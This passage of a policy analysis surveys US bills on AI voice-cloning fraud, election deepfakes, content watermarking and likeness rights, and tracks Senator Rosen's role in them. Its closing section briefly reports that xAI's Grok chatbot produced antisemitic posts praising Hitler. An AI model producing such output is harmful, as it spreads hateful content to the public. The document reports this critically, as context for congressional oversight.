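The AI Scam Prevention Act would close this gap. Its ban on giving scammers substantial help might matter even more, because the helpers would usually be easier to find than the caller. The FTC could pursue an American company that sold the scammer his cloning software and should have known how he would use it, or a person in Nevada who moved the $5,000 for him.

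The AI Fraud Accountability Act would give prosecutors another charge, but its maximum sentence is far below that for wire fraud. If a recording of the call survived, the defendant could also argue, as under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, that the fake was not realistic enough to meet the definition, a test that does not apply to wire fraud.

Under the QUIET Act, a caller using AI to imitate a grandson's voice would have to disclose at the start of the call that the voice was artificial. No scammer would do that, but failing to disclose it would be a violation regardless of intent. Using AI to defraud the person called would also double the maximum fine, for example from $10,000 to $20,000.

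The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would set up a task force rather than create a new criminal offence. The task force might recommend that banks use AI to spot and delay unusual payments by older customers. This could help a retiree targeted by a scam more than a new offence would, because her bank has the last chance to stop the transfer. The Stop the Scammers Act would help her if the bank had broken consumer finance law and the CFPB used its extra money to investigate.

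### Callers beyond the law's reach

One objection to these bills is that fraud is already a crime and many callers are abroad. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told a Commerce Committee hearing on 15 April 2026 that many scams come from foreign call centres where people "don't bat an eye at the risk of civil enforcement from the FTC", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026). The brief report does not mention Rosen, so it is unclear whether she spoke.

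Ferguson's point is a serious problem for the QUIET Act, because doubling fines will not deter scammers who do not expect to pay them. It also weakens the case for the FTC powers in the other bills, except where the scammers have helpers in the United States.

Supporters of the AI Fraud Accountability Act reply that the law needs to keep up with the technology. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester said the bill would update the statutes, and Vern Buchanan, a Florida Republican who co-leads the House version, said it would make clear that people who use AI to defraud Americans will face prosecution. *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), from Blunt Rochester's office, lists Microsoft, the Bank Policy Institute, and AARP, which represents older Americans, among the bill's backers. A clearer law might encourage prosecutors to take more cases, but the wire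 fraud statute already covers the retiree's call.

The bill does more about foreign callers. It would apply to acts committed abroad and give the FTC 90 days to identify the ten countries where most of this fraud against Americans originates. The agency could then make agreements with those countries to get help from their police, and the attorney general would have to review existing agreements. The results would depend on foreign governments, and those that tolerate scam centres may have little interest in helping.

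Rosen became a cosponsor of S. 2950, a separate bill on overseas fraud, on 1 December 2025, according to GovInfo's *ROSEN, JACKY (a Senator from Nevada)*. The bill deals with foreign scam compounds that defraud Americans and the criminal organisations behind them. These compounds are guarded sites, many in South-East Asia, where gangs run online fraud, often with trafficked workers. The index entry does not mention AI, but the bill is a more direct response than a higher robocall fine to the problem Ferguson described.

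The usual loss figures do not separate AI scams from other fraud, so it is hard to judge how much money any of these bills would save. CyberScoop, citing FTC data, reported that American consumers lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, 25 percent more than the year before. The AI Scam Prevention Act would require the FTC to report each year on the number and types of AI scams it identifies, which would at least give Congress better evidence.

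### Elections, labels and likenesses

Rosen has not visibly led on deepfakes in elections. Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in 2023, and supporters reintroduced it in 2025. It would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made recordings or images of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. GovInfo's index of the bills Rosen cosponsored in 2025 has only one entry under elections, a constitutional amendment on campaign money, so she does not appear to have cosponsored the deepfake bill that year.

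The FAIR Act of 2026, by Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Alex Padilla of California, would ban knowingly spreading false AI-made content about who may vote, or when, where or how to vote, with the aim of stopping someone from voting. It would also cover fake depictions of election officials meant to intimidate them or deter voters. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the material, but the bill would not create a general crime.

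Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception* compares the deception the bill targets to the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home. Two other senators lead the bill, though Rosen may have cosponsored it.

Rosen also did not sign two letters that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico led on AI in campaign advertising. In 2023, Luján and his cosigners asked the Federal Election Commission to reconsider its refusal to seek public comment on whether existing law covers deceptive AI ads, according to his office's *Luján, Schiff, Klobuchar Lead Bicameral Letter Urging FEC to Reconsider AI Decision*. In 2024, he urged the Federal Communications Commission to require disclosure of AI in political ads on radio and television, according to his office's *Luján, Colleagues Urge the FCC to Require Disclosure* (2024). Only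 eight senators signed each letter, so Rosen's absence does not show that she disagreed.

The COPIED Act (S. 1396) would create binding rules on tracing where content came from, the idea behind the earlier Deepfake Task Force Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for watermarks and records of content's origin, and removing those records would be illegal. Journalists and artists could attach the records to their work and sue people who used it to train AI without permission. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* names Maria Cantwell of Washington, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico as the bill's leaders. The Congressional Record Index for 2025 does not link Rosen to the bill.

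The NO FAKES Act has got further. It would give people an intellectual property right in their voice and likeness, require platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes, and ban products designed mainly to make them. The ban is closer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act to what Rosen asked for in 2024. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill would let users contest a mistaken removal. The grandson in the Las Vegas case would gain a legal right over his voice, but he would still have to find the caller who used it.

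The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Several senators, including Cruz, raised concerns about free speech. NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that platforms would remove lawful content to avoid penalties, which can reach $750,000 per work. Chris Coons of Delaware sponsors the bill, which had 15 cosponsors at the time of the vote. Rosen was not one of the four senators who introduced the revised version in May, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), but she may be among the other cosponsors.

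### Rosen's questions about Grok

Rosen has pressed an AI developer more directly over antisemitism than over fraud. In July 2025, she and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wrote to xAI asking it to account for antisemitic output from its chatbot Grok, which had praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X that month. She also questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about Grok. The AI fraud bills mostly target people who misuse the technology rather than the companies that build it.
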